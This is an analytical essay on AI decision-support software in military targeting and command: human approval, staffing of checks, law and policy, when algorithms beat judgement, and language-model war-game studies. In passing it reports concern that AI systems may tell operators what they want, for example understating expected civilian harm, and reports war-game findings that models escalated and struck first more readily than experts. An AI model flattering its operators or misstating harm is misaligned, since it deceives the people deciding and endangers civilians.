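Suppose the software recommends an airstrike on a building that overlooks the crossing, and the commander has 12 minutes to decide. Her staff could make four checks, which the table below compares using invented numbers. Harm is her own rating, from 0 to 100, of how bad it would be to miss the error. A check's rough value per minute is the harm multiplied by the chance of finding an error, divided by the minutes the check takes.

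| Check | Minutes | Chance of finding an error | Harm if missed | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch current drone video for civilians | 5 | 5% | 100 | 1.00 |
| Ask the squadron about the pilots' qualifications | 2 | 10% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rerun the weapon ranking with other weights | 4 | 30% | 2 | 0.15 |
| Recalculate the fuel | 5 | 2% | 10 | 0.04 |

The top three checks take 11 minutes. The video check comes first, although it will probably show nothing, because nobody can undo a strike that kills civilians. The check most likely to find an error comes third, because that error would only mean a slightly worse choice of weapon.

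These ratings are guesses, so they need their own sensitivity test. The video stays at the top unless the commander gives civilian deaths a rating below 25, and no reasonable rating would be that low. If four people are free, they can do all four checks at once.

She still has a legal duty to verify the target, however she ranks the checks. If 12 minutes is not enough time to watch the video and nothing forces her to strike now, she should postpone the strike.

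A staff can fill in a table like this beforehand for common types of decision and turn the results into standing rules, since nobody will do it under fire. If errors would be minor and reversible, as when the software redirects a drone, officers could accept the recommendations and review a sample of them later. Moving a reserve brigade is more serious but still reversible, so the staff could check the main assumption and set a latest time for recalling it. A strike on a building would require a recent observation, an independent source and the commander's own approval. British ethical risk assessments already use tiered referral, according to *The UK's AI Principles*, and a headquarters could likewise refer the most serious recommendations to the most senior people.

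### Whether commanders have the expertise

A commander does not have to calculate calibration herself. Few commanders have studied statistics, so a critic could reasonably doubt that they can judge the analysis, but they already rely on weather forecasters, engineers and doctors whose work they could not repeat. A commander needs to know what the software is for, where it has failed and how sure her staff is of the answer. Only she can decide whether crossing an hour sooner is worth the extra danger to her soldiers.

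A colonel can learn enough about military AI to ask good questions. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) has written an *AI Handbook* for NATO commanders. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* goes further and recommends that senior decision-makers take part in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. An afternoon watching the software fail on old cases would probably teach the colonel more than a lecture on algorithms. She would have to repeat the exercise for each type of system because, as Wood and colleagues argue, criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another.

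The objection is stronger for complex systems. The ICRC, drawing on Holland Michel's report, accepts that users who are willing to examine such a system's output may still be unable to. Probasco and colleagues describe a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. They argue that giving it to a senior commander would be irresponsible because she lacks the background knowledge to notice errors or missing warning signs. Training commanders would not fully solve this, so an army would have to restrict the tool to people who can check its output, or to questions simple enough for its users to check. If nobody on the staff can say what the software optimised or where engineers tested it, the commander should treat its recommendation as an untested suggestion.

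A commander also needs enough staff to answer her questions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by capable software may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still require. A headquarters that uses the software to cut its staff may lose the people who had time to answer, even if its commander knows the right questions. Experiments are needed to test whether officers who do have the time catch the software's mistakes.

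## The case that human approval is not enough

Critics, including legal scholars, human-rights groups and some policy researchers, think that commanders using recommendation software often lack the time, staff or freedom to refuse its recommendations. They argue that a commander in that position does not oversee the system, even though her name is on the order. Better training for commanders would not satisfy these critics, who want rules that bind the institution, such as who must review a target and what records to keep, and limits on how it uses the software. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

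### What a person needs in order to refuse

Targeting software may show a commander ten targets picked from several thousand possibilities. She can reject any of them, but she cannot see what the software left out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the decision before any person is involved. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks on power, water and other civilian infrastructure, where the software affects what a commander can foresee, compare and justify. For example, a program may estimate that a strike on an electricity substation will injure nobody nearby. If it has no model of the power grid, it will not show that the substation powers the pumps that supply a hospital with water. The commander then sees a low estimate of harm that seems to justify the strike, and nothing on the screen prompts her to ask about the water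 supply.

The law requires a value judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch fears that states will come to treat a probability as a substitute for that judgement, and that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as a result. Because the change would be slow, testing this prediction would take years of records.

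Critics often add that officers will defer to the machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars have repeated this claim without evidence from targeting, and an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias. The rest of the critics' case does not depend on officers deferring. Even an officer who suspects a recommendation is wrong cannot check the target with one screen and a minute to decide.

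Kahn (2025) agrees that approval offers little protection, writing in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She also warns that compulsory human control can cause accidents. According to the flight manual for the Navy F/A-18, the pilot must keep out of the loop during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle more safely than a pilot can. Kahn would rather improve testing, training and organisation than require a person at every step. Her example supports this approach for aircraft launches, which pose nearly the same physical problem every time. Engineers can work out the right answer to that problem in advance, which they cannot do for a decision about a building in an enemy city.

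### Half an hour for each target

U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An essay in War on the Rocks calculates that this pace leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That figure describes the pace of the strikes better than the time anyone spent on a target, because staff had some days to assess the first targets and many people worked on them at once.

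Counting the labour is more useful. The table again assumes that an analyst needs 30 minutes to check a target's entry. This figure is a guess, so some rows use other times.

| Workload | Time per target | Analyst-hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 targets (daily average over 38 days) | 30 minutes | 171 | 22 |
| 1,000 targets | 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1,000 targets | 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
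| 1,000 targets, each checked by two analysts | 30 minutes per analyst | 1,000 | 125 |
| 1,000 targets | 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |
| 24,000 decisions (1,000 an hour for a day) | 30 minutes | 12,000 | 1,500 |

Sixty-three analysts are not many for a command at war. An army could therefore check targets at this pace if it assigned the people, which weakens the claim that it is impossible.

Spending half an hour checking each target would also reduce the staff savings promised for the software. A targeting cell of 20 people, the size reported for the 18th Airborne Corps, could check 320 targets in eight hours if its members did nothing else. At the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, the checks would take 1,500 people a day working eight-hour shifts, three-quarters of the 2,000 that the software supposedly made unnecessary. Many of those decisions would be quick dismissals, so the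 real number would be lower, but still far above 20.

Analysts can divide the checking among themselves, but fewer people have the authority to approve a strike. A commander who spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 83 hours. She would have to delegate most approvals or approve whole lists, including entries she had never read.

### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany make a separate argument, which would apply even if every target were correct. The law of armed conflict does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike everything the law allows. Software that finds targets faster partly removes that last limit. To illustrate, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that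 generates 50 a day, which would be more than 180 times as many over a year.

A general's account suggests that this limit was real. Michael Kurilla, who led U.S. Central Command before Admiral Cooper, recalled that the difficulty of gathering and analysing data partly limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan around 2010. He said his command later built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, according to Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

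More careful approval of individual strikes would not limit the total number of civilian deaths. Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian and offers enough military advantage to make that lawful. A hundred such strikes would kill about 100 civilians, and 18,250 would kill about 18,250. A lawyer who assesses each attack separately could correctly approve them all, because the proportionality rule weighs an attack's expected civilian harm against its military advantage and sets no cap on the total.

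According to the War on the Rocks essay, British targeting doctrine leaves room for restraint by having a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike and a separate policy adviser consider whether it should. The essay gives the example of an enemy commander who is also quietly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. A policy adviser who receives 50 targets a day has much less time to discover something like that than one who receives two a week.

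Shereshevsky acknowledges that the restraint argument is theoretical. An army with a list of 50 targets still needs the missiles to hit them. He also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software. Allied bombers destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without it. A useful test would compare similar campaigns by the same army before and after it adopted the software, although the enemy, the terrain and the orders would probably have changed too.

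Shereshevsky and Shany explore several remedies, including a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that decision-support systems assist. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit harm to civilians only when the target was of high value. Shereshevsky cautions that lawyers would have to define "high value", and that a defender might place more of its soldiers and equipment among civilians to push every strike over the threshold.

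An army could also avoid the stricter rule by claiming that its analysts had found the target themselves. If the same software estimates the expected harm, the threshold is only as reliable as that estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI systems may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians.

### Who is responsible

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people. An attacking force must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, including verifying the target. Commanders have these duties whatever technology they use, but Lyngaas reports that the law sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the process leading to a strike.

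Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, with Israel's reported use of Lavender as an example. For a list of suspected fighters, a lawyer might have to decide what kinds of membership make someone a lawful target. An analyst then has to judge whether a particular man is such a member, and somebody has to confirm that he is the man in the house. An officer who approves the strike after looking at a video of the house has checked, at most, that the right man is there.

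Much depends on what counts as "feasible", which in practice means what a force can reasonably do in the circumstances. If an army plans 1,000 strikes for a day of its own choosing and assigns ten people to review them, it has created its own shortage of time. It would be odd to call a check infeasible merely because the army chose not to staff it. A force responding to a surprise attack has a much stronger case that it lacked the time.

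A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the highest-ranking U.S. military officer, said that an investigation into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output. Everyone involved might pass that test, because the analyst relied on the database, the lawyer relied on the analyst, and the commander relied on both of them. The strike could then kill civilians even though no one acted unreasonably.

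Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would help if that person had the time and authority to stop the strike. Otherwise, the Pentagon would only have decided in advance whom to blame. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out that the law is based on the assumption that people remain sufficiently aware of a system's output, or in control of it, and naming a person does not make that assumption true.

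### An American directive about weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023 and still in effect in May 2026, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

Software that draws up a list of targets is outside the directive because it does not fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have paid it little attention because they presume that it preserves human judgement. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* cites a researcher named Taylor, who similarly expects such software to face less scrutiny than autonomous weapons and far fewer obstacles to deployment. Oddly, the directive covers a program that chooses a building and launches the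 missile itself, but not one that chooses the same building and has an officer approve the strike a minute later.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and lawyers would have to review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already do for weapons.

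The department may revise the directive for other reasons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under-secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and gave mine-hunting systems and missile defence as examples. Such an update could make autonomous weapons easier to use but still not cover target lists.

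### Congress and the United Nations

Democratic senators introduced three bills on military AI in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Senator Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act is the most relevant to decision support because it would require the Pentagon to record how it selected targets, so that investigators could review an engagement afterwards. It would also require a review before the military fielded a system and another whenever its AI changed significantly. However, MeriTalk says the bill covers uses of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, so it might not apply to software that only recommends targets. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Senator Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes that no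 person had authorised.

Congress might also act through the annual defence policy bill. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). That same month, Wilbanks and Chappell argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the senators' efforts still left important gaps in the protection of civilians. In late November, negotiators were still reconciling the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, so it was not yet clear which AI rules would become law.

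International texts are weaker still on decision support. The US-launched 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it is not binding. Training also does not address the critics' main complaint, because a well-trained officer still cannot check a target without time or a second source.

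The UN weapons talks in Geneva cover autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). A person approves each strike that Maven recommends, so even a strict treaty on such weapons might not affect Maven.

No such treaty is close. A five-day review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A group of government experts has two years to do this and will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

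About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Most governments therefore want rules on autonomous weapons, but several of the strongest military powers oppose the ones proposed. Decision support is more likely to come up in separate UN exchanges on military AI, such as those in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch set out its concerns.

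### The civilian-harm offices

Without new rules, the main protection is the army's own staff. In 2022, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence as part of a wider programme to reduce civilian casualties. The plan was to place specialists in targeting teams, where they could question a strike before it happened.

In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported that this work was largely "inactive". ProPublica reports in *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth "Defunded and Impeded" Efforts* that the programme was still expanding when it lost momentum under Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Current and former personnel told ProPublica that the department had cut it by about 90% by the time of the school strike in Minab, leaving only a handful of people. Ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts might violate federal law and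 asked for current staffing and funding figures. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to answer ProPublica's questions and said the department would reply to the lawmakers directly.

The 90% figure comes from insiders, some of whom may have lost their jobs and so had reason to exaggerate, but the inspector general works inside the department and had no obvious reason to do so. Neither source shows that the missing specialists would have caught the error at Minab, and they might have read the same wrong label as everyone else.

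The cuts still support the critics on an important point, because the department could afford to check its targets. On the assumption above, checking 1,000 takes about 63 people. The department chose to reduce a staff whose job included asking such questions, while its January strategy pressed every part of the military to use more AI. In a September letter, Democratic lawmakers complained that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, as Briseño (2026) reports in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

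### The military's reply

Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Cooper also says that people remain responsible for decisions to use force. He says AI lets leaders sift data in seconds and decide faster than the enemy can react.

No published evidence contradicts the claim that people approve the strikes, and critics accept it. They question whether the person who approves a strike could have refused. The Pentagon could answer them by publishing how often reviewers reject recommendations, how long they spend on each one and how many errors are found afterwards. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, because the reviewers could be careless or the recommendations could be good.

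The operational reply is stronger, because a launcher that a staff spends half an hour checking may fire in the meantime and kill people. At the Senate hearing, Michael gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. The ICRC also acknowledges the argument that decision-support systems can help forces follow the law and reduce the risk to civilians, because they analyse more information more quickly. Without the software, a force might know less about who is in a building.

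An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of striking the wrong target. A staff could spend ten more minutes checking a suspected launcher. There is a 20% chance that it will fire in that time, killing five soldiers on average, so waiting adds one expected death. There is also a 5% chance that the vehicle is a bus with 20 civilians aboard. If the check always caught that error, it would prevent one expected death, and the two risks would be equal. This calculation cannot settle a commander's legal duties, but it shows why the type of target matters. If the target is a building labelled "barracks", waiting ten minutes may add almost no risk.

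The need for speed justifies quick decisions about missiles and launchers much better than it justifies quick decisions about a long list of fixed buildings on a day the attacker chose. Supporters of quick decisions may reply that surprise matters on the first day and that a smaller opening attack gives the enemy time to recover. That is a serious disadvantage, but an army can avoid much of it by checking the buildings before the war.

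The War on the Rocks essay accepts that Western forces have to keep pace with their adversaries, but argues that they cannot do so with their present oversight. It proposes redesigning oversight to use AI as well. For instance, a second AI system could challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person sees it. The essay concedes that questioning the software's reasoning could use up the time the software saves. And if the second system uses the same database as the first, it may repeat the same mistakes.

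### Comparing the remedies

Mandatory vetting would deal most directly with wrong targets. American doctrine makes it optional, and commanders reportedly set aside warnings before the strike on Minab, so a stricter rule would have to be harder to ignore. The software could keep a fixed target off the strike list until an analyst had entered the date and source of a new observation. The analyst might still see the barracks she expected in the new picture, so vetting works best when a second person checks the picture too.

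That person should be independent of the staff that wants the strike, because a reviewer whose next promotion depends on the commander has a reason to agree with her. The civilian-harm specialists could have done this work if they had reported to someone outside the command and had the authority to pause a strike. The department could also cut their jobs. Congress had required the centre by law, but that evidently did not protect its staff, so a future law might also have to set minimum staffing.

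Investigators need audit records to learn from a mistake, although the records come too late to save anyone from it. After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 killed the wrong people, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs that would allow the same for AI, including readable traces of the model's reasoning. Since a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, the logs should also record the model's version, its inputs, what the officer saw and how long she looked at it. An inspector could then spot a problem without understanding the model, for example if one officer had approved 400 targets in a row at 20 seconds each.

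These three remedies catch errors or help people learn from them, but they don't address the restraint argument, because a target list can be very long even if every target on it has been properly checked. IE University's *When AI Goes to War* mentions limits on AI-driven target generation as a possible response. A fixed cap would be arbitrary, since 100 targets may be too many in a crowded city and too few against an invading army.

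A better limit might depend on the number of reviewers. If one person spends half an hour checking each target, ten reviewers can check 160 in an eight-hour shift, so a command with ten reviewers could strike at most 160 fixed targets a day. To strike 1,000, it would need 63 reviewers. Incoming missiles and forces already attacking would have to be exempt, and a commander might be tempted to put too many targets in those categories. She could also get more targets approved by cutting each check to five minutes. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify the evidence a reviewer must obtain, such as a recent image and a source that did not copy the old label.

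## Which military decisions are regular enough for an algorithm?

Supporters of standardised decisions and defenders of trained judgement disagree first about how far war follows regular patterns. A formula built from past cases helps only if future cases resemble them, and an officer's experience has the same limit. Kahneman distrusted expert intuition and Klein admired it, but after working together for several years on when it deserves trust, they published an answer in 2009 that both accepted.

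### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trust intuition only in a "valid" environment, where there are stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person must also have learned those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers questioned them and identified the signs they used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders have no such signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help.

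People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them himself. An army would make a similar mistake if it recorded every man killed in a strike as a fighter, because every strike would then seem to confirm the intelligence behind it.

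Algorithms need regularity too, but they can use weaker signals than people can. A person would hardly notice a sign that is right 55% of the time, and would not apply it consistently. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently. An army could try fitting a formula to an experienced targeting officer's judgements, to apply her rules more consistently than she does.

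Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people when the signals are very weak, and also when the environment is so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. They agree that building an algorithm has strict requirements:

- People know which variables matter.
- They can measure the outcome reliably.
- They have a body of similar cases.
- The benefit justifies the cost.
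- Conditions are unlikely to change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete.

In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Kahneman and Klein class both warfare and poker as highly valid but uncertain, because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it. They give no evidence for this, and the comparison overstates how much commanders can learn from experience. A poker player plays thousands of hands under fixed rules and soon sees who won each one, while a general may command in only one war. Poker does show that people can learn a game in which the opponent bluffs.

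"Warfare" is also too broad, because the same professional may be skilled at one task and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters and test pilots, but poor performance among intelligence analysts and people who select personnel. An army therefore has to apply the test to one kind of decision at a time.

### Four decisions

Forecasting spare parts meets nearly all the requirements. A helicopter pump either works or does not, mechanics record each replacement, and a large fleet produces new cases every week. Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 hours a month and a pump fails once every 200 hours on average. The fleet needs five pumps in an average month, but if failures occur at random, a stock of five will be too small in about 38% of months, and a stock of eight in about 7%. Few storekeepers could estimate this by feel, so an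 army should let an algorithm place the routine orders. Someone should still watch for changes in conditions that the formula does not account for. If wartime flying triples, the forecast will correctly rise to 15 pumps in an average month. If the fleet also moves to a desert where dust doubles the failure rate, it will need 30, but a formula trained in a mild climate will still forecast 15.

Matching aircraft to known tasks is mostly calculation. A staff can assign ten aircraft to ten tasks in 3,628,800 ways, far too many for people to compare. The staff knows the range, fuel and weapon loads, and can test a plan against them before takeoff. People under pressure forget such figures, as they did in DASH 3. Commanders should normally accept the software's match once the staff has checked its data. This applies only after somebody has set the tasks, because choosing whether to protect a convoy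 or bomb a bridge is a question of priorities. Judging whether the aircraft will get past the enemy's air defences also requires a forecast about an opponent, not just a calculation from known figures.

Identifying vehicles suits an algorithm in some ways but not others. A missile launcher has a fixed shape, and armies can photograph thousands of vehicles whose type they already know. But feedback in war is poor because a strike may leave nothing to identify, and the enemy can use deception. Suppose a model flags 18 launchers and 2 lorries as launchers, so 90% of its flags are correct. The enemy then sets out 40 decoys, and the model flags 30 of them too. The same model now flags 50 objects, of which only 36% are launchers.

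The decoys may fool an officer watching the same video, but she might still wonder why so many launchers are standing in the open. Klein regards noticing that something does not fit as a mark of expertise. The software is good enough to search the video and choose where to send a drone for a closer look. But before a strike, the staff needs a different kind of observation, such as a heat image showing whether a launcher's engine has been running.

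Predicting whether an enemy will escalate fails most of the requirements. There are few comparable crises, and the enemy's leaders may not have decided yet. The feedback is also misleading. If a commander reinforces the border after a warning and the enemy holds back, she cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or the reinforcements worked. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock, which found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They conclude that such events are close to unpredictable, which is as much a reason to distrust a general's hunch as an algorithm's forecast.

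Algorithms are more promising for short-term questions. Whether the enemy will shell a town tonight may depend on ammunition deliveries and radio traffic, which a staff can count, and the staff will know the answer by morning. An algorithm could reasonably contribute to that forecast. A commander should not let an algorithm, or one confident officer, settle whether a strike will bring a neighbouring state into the war.

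### Enemies, rare events and changed conditions

Johnson bases part of his case against automating command on the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, who wrote that war is directed at "an animate object that reacts". Johnson argues that machines cannot predict how such an interaction will end, and that automation generally helps when information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable. His point about good information fits the four decisions well. His argument about machines also counts against human judgement, because a reacting enemy defeats human forecasters too. The enemy can build decoys, but some facts are beyond his control, such as how far an aircraft flies on a full tank.

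Officers may also adapt to decoys faster than engineers can update a model. An officer who discovers the first decoy can warn every other unit by radio within minutes. Engineers may need weeks to collect pictures of the decoys, retrain the model and test it, and by then the enemy may have built a different kind.

Rare events leave too few cases to learn from. Loan defaults are also fairly rare, and Kahneman and Klein regard algorithms that predict them as a clear success, but banks have records of a great many loans. If none of 30 comparable crises had ended in nuclear use, the true risk could still be almost 10% per crisis, because a risk of 9.5% would produce that result about one time in 20. A model trained on those 30 crises would have no example of the outcome that matters most, and no serving officer would have seen one either.

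Conditions may also change, as they did for the pump forecast in the desert, so Kahneman and Klein want people to keep monitoring both the algorithm and its environment. A supply unit can do this by comparing each month's forecast with the number of pumps it used. When outcomes are known late or not at all, a model can get worse without anyone noticing.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

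Some decisions remain disputed even when everyone has the same information. Suppose one medic reaches two people with equally serious wounds, a soldier from her own unit and a stranger. Nobody can train an algorithm on the right answer, because experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first.

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studies such choices in a programme called In the Moment. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with triage (deciding whom to treat first) in small units and then move to mass-casualty events. The method comes from medical imaging, according to Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations*. When experts mark a boundary on a scan in different places, evaluators check over many trials whether the algorithm's boundary falls within the experts' range. DARPA looks for a similar range in people's priorities.

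Researchers first give medics scenarios that reveal their "attributes", such as how strongly they favour their own unit. There is no fixed list of attributes, according to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). *ALIGN* (2025) describes a set of triage scenarios based on six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and attention to protocol.

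The researchers then align an algorithm with a particular medic, which means setting it to follow her priorities. Kitware, one of the contractors, explains in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's own score. For example, treating the soldier might rate 0.9 for favouring one's own unit, and treating the stranger 0.1. The algorithm would then pick the soldier for a medic who scores 0.8 and the stranger for one who scores 0.2. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tests this method, counts the answer closest to the chosen profile as correct, so its accuracy figures do not measure whether patients would survive.

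The evaluation team, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, recruited 75 military medical personnel, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64 in a set of slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. When participants had to choose between an aligned algorithm and an unaligned one, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60%.

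The link between alignment and trust was much weaker. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The two results are compatible because a medic can slightly prefer one algorithm in nearly every comparison without trusting either much.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that the "medic" was AI. The account does not include results.

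In the Moment is closer to the opposite of standardisation, because two medics with different priorities would get algorithms that rank the same patients differently for treatment. An army could impose one profile on everybody, but someone would have to choose it. Medics like an algorithm that matches their priorities, but that does not show that the priorities are good. The algorithm can apply a priority consistently once someone with the authority has set it.

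### Language models in war games

Researchers have also used war games to test whether language models escalate conflicts. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential study by Rivera and colleagues in which models ran eight invented countries in a 14-day game. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no crisis, but the models escalated early in every scenario and never de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

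In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew this had happened. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Every game ended with a winner, so the players may have had less reason to compromise than real leaders do.

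Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three that had a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. However, six games are very few, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. If each game had been a coin toss, one of the models would still have won every open-ended game and lost every game with a deadline about 3% of the time.

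Payne's models played only each other and copies of themselves. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025), the models generally followed similar strategies to the experts, but were more likely to strike first and to use autonomous weapons. Payne adds that they did not properly account for differences between opponents.

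The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *Causal Reasoning* cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which all five models tested gave significantly inconsistent answers under identical conditions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark measures such effects by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

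*Causal Reasoning* also reports its own test, which compared three models with six officers, from new second lieutenants to colonels with more than 32 years' service. The models and officers all analysed ten battles with names, dates and places removed. The researchers ran each model five times per battle, which could have shown how consistent it was, but they based the comparison on the fifth run because it was more coherent and complete. They attribute the improvement to repetition, but each run began in a fresh session, so nothing should have carried over. Choosing the best run also makes the models look better than they would to an officer who asks once.

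The scoring is doubtful too. The researchers compared the answers with historical outcomes, but the scenarios came from a website for miniature wargames, and some of the battles, such as a 1977 clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany, never took place. This test is weak evidence that models can support planning, though the researchers may be right that they can.

War games can expose faults in a model. If its advice on a nuclear strike changes with the language of the question, a commander should not rely on it, whatever the right answer is. But games cannot show how a real enemy would respond, or whether the model's advice would have turned out better than an expert's. The experts in these games also had no lives at stake, and Tetlock's results give little reason to treat their forecasts as correct.

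Variation between runs also undermines the main argument for a standard procedure. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in 70% of runs and a strike in the other 30%. Two headquarters that each run it once will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If each runs it nine times and takes the majority answer, they will still get different answers about 18% of the time. Engineers can remove most of the randomness, so that the same text nearly always produces the same answer, but two staffs will seldom describe a crisis in the same words. Officers deciding without the model might disagree even more often.

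### Scoring forecasts from real operations

None of these war-game studies compares forecasts with the outcomes of real operations. An army could make this comparison by having officers record the probability of an event, such as the enemy shelling a bridge within 24 hours, before they see the software's estimate. Someone outside the staff would then record whether the event happened.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts' accuracy, is their mean squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

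| Forecast of shelling | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
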